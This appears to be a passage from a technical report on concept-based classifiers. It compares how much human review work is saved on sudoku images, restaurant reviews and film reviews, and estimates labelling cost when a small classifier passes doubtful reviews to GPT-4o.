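| Up to 3 concepts per doubtful puzzle | 84.0 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 66.6 |
| All concepts of each doubtful puzzle | 88.5 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 66.6 |

An ordinary network without concepts could label only 2.6% of the clear images and 4.3% of the blurred ones at the required accuracy, so most of the saving came from using concepts at all. Checking up to three concepts added 7.8 points to the saving on the blurred images but only 2.1 points on the clear ones, which is less than the measurement uncertainty. Checking every concept took more work and still left some puzzles undecided.

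Checking concepts would save less work on restaurant reviews. They have only four concepts, so by this measure each check takes a quarter of the work of a full review. Suppose a classifier can label 70% of reviews alone, and checking one concept settles half of the rest. Coverage rises to 85%, the checks take 7.5% of the work of reviewing everything by hand, and the work saved rises from 70% to 77.5%. Checking all four concepts in the doubtful reviews would take 30%, so the work saved would still be 70% even if that settled every one. Many reviews with a wrong rating also have no wrong concept to find. Sudoku is unusually favourable because its 27 conditions fully determine the answer.

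For most text classifiers, letting a person read the whole text is simpler. If a classifier passes 20% of a million reviews to a person, reading them at 30 seconds each takes about 1,670 hours, compared with 8,330 hours for all of them. A larger model could classify the doubtful reviews before a person reads any. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured, running a small classifier on a million film reviews and GPT-4o on the most doubtful 20% would cost about $200, compared with $843 for GPT-4o on all of them. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how well the larger model classifies the doubtful reviews, which the team would have to measure.

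Neither arrangement catches errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, because no one reviews those texts. The team should therefore also review a random sample of the labels the classifier assigned alone. Checking 300 labels takes two and a half hours.
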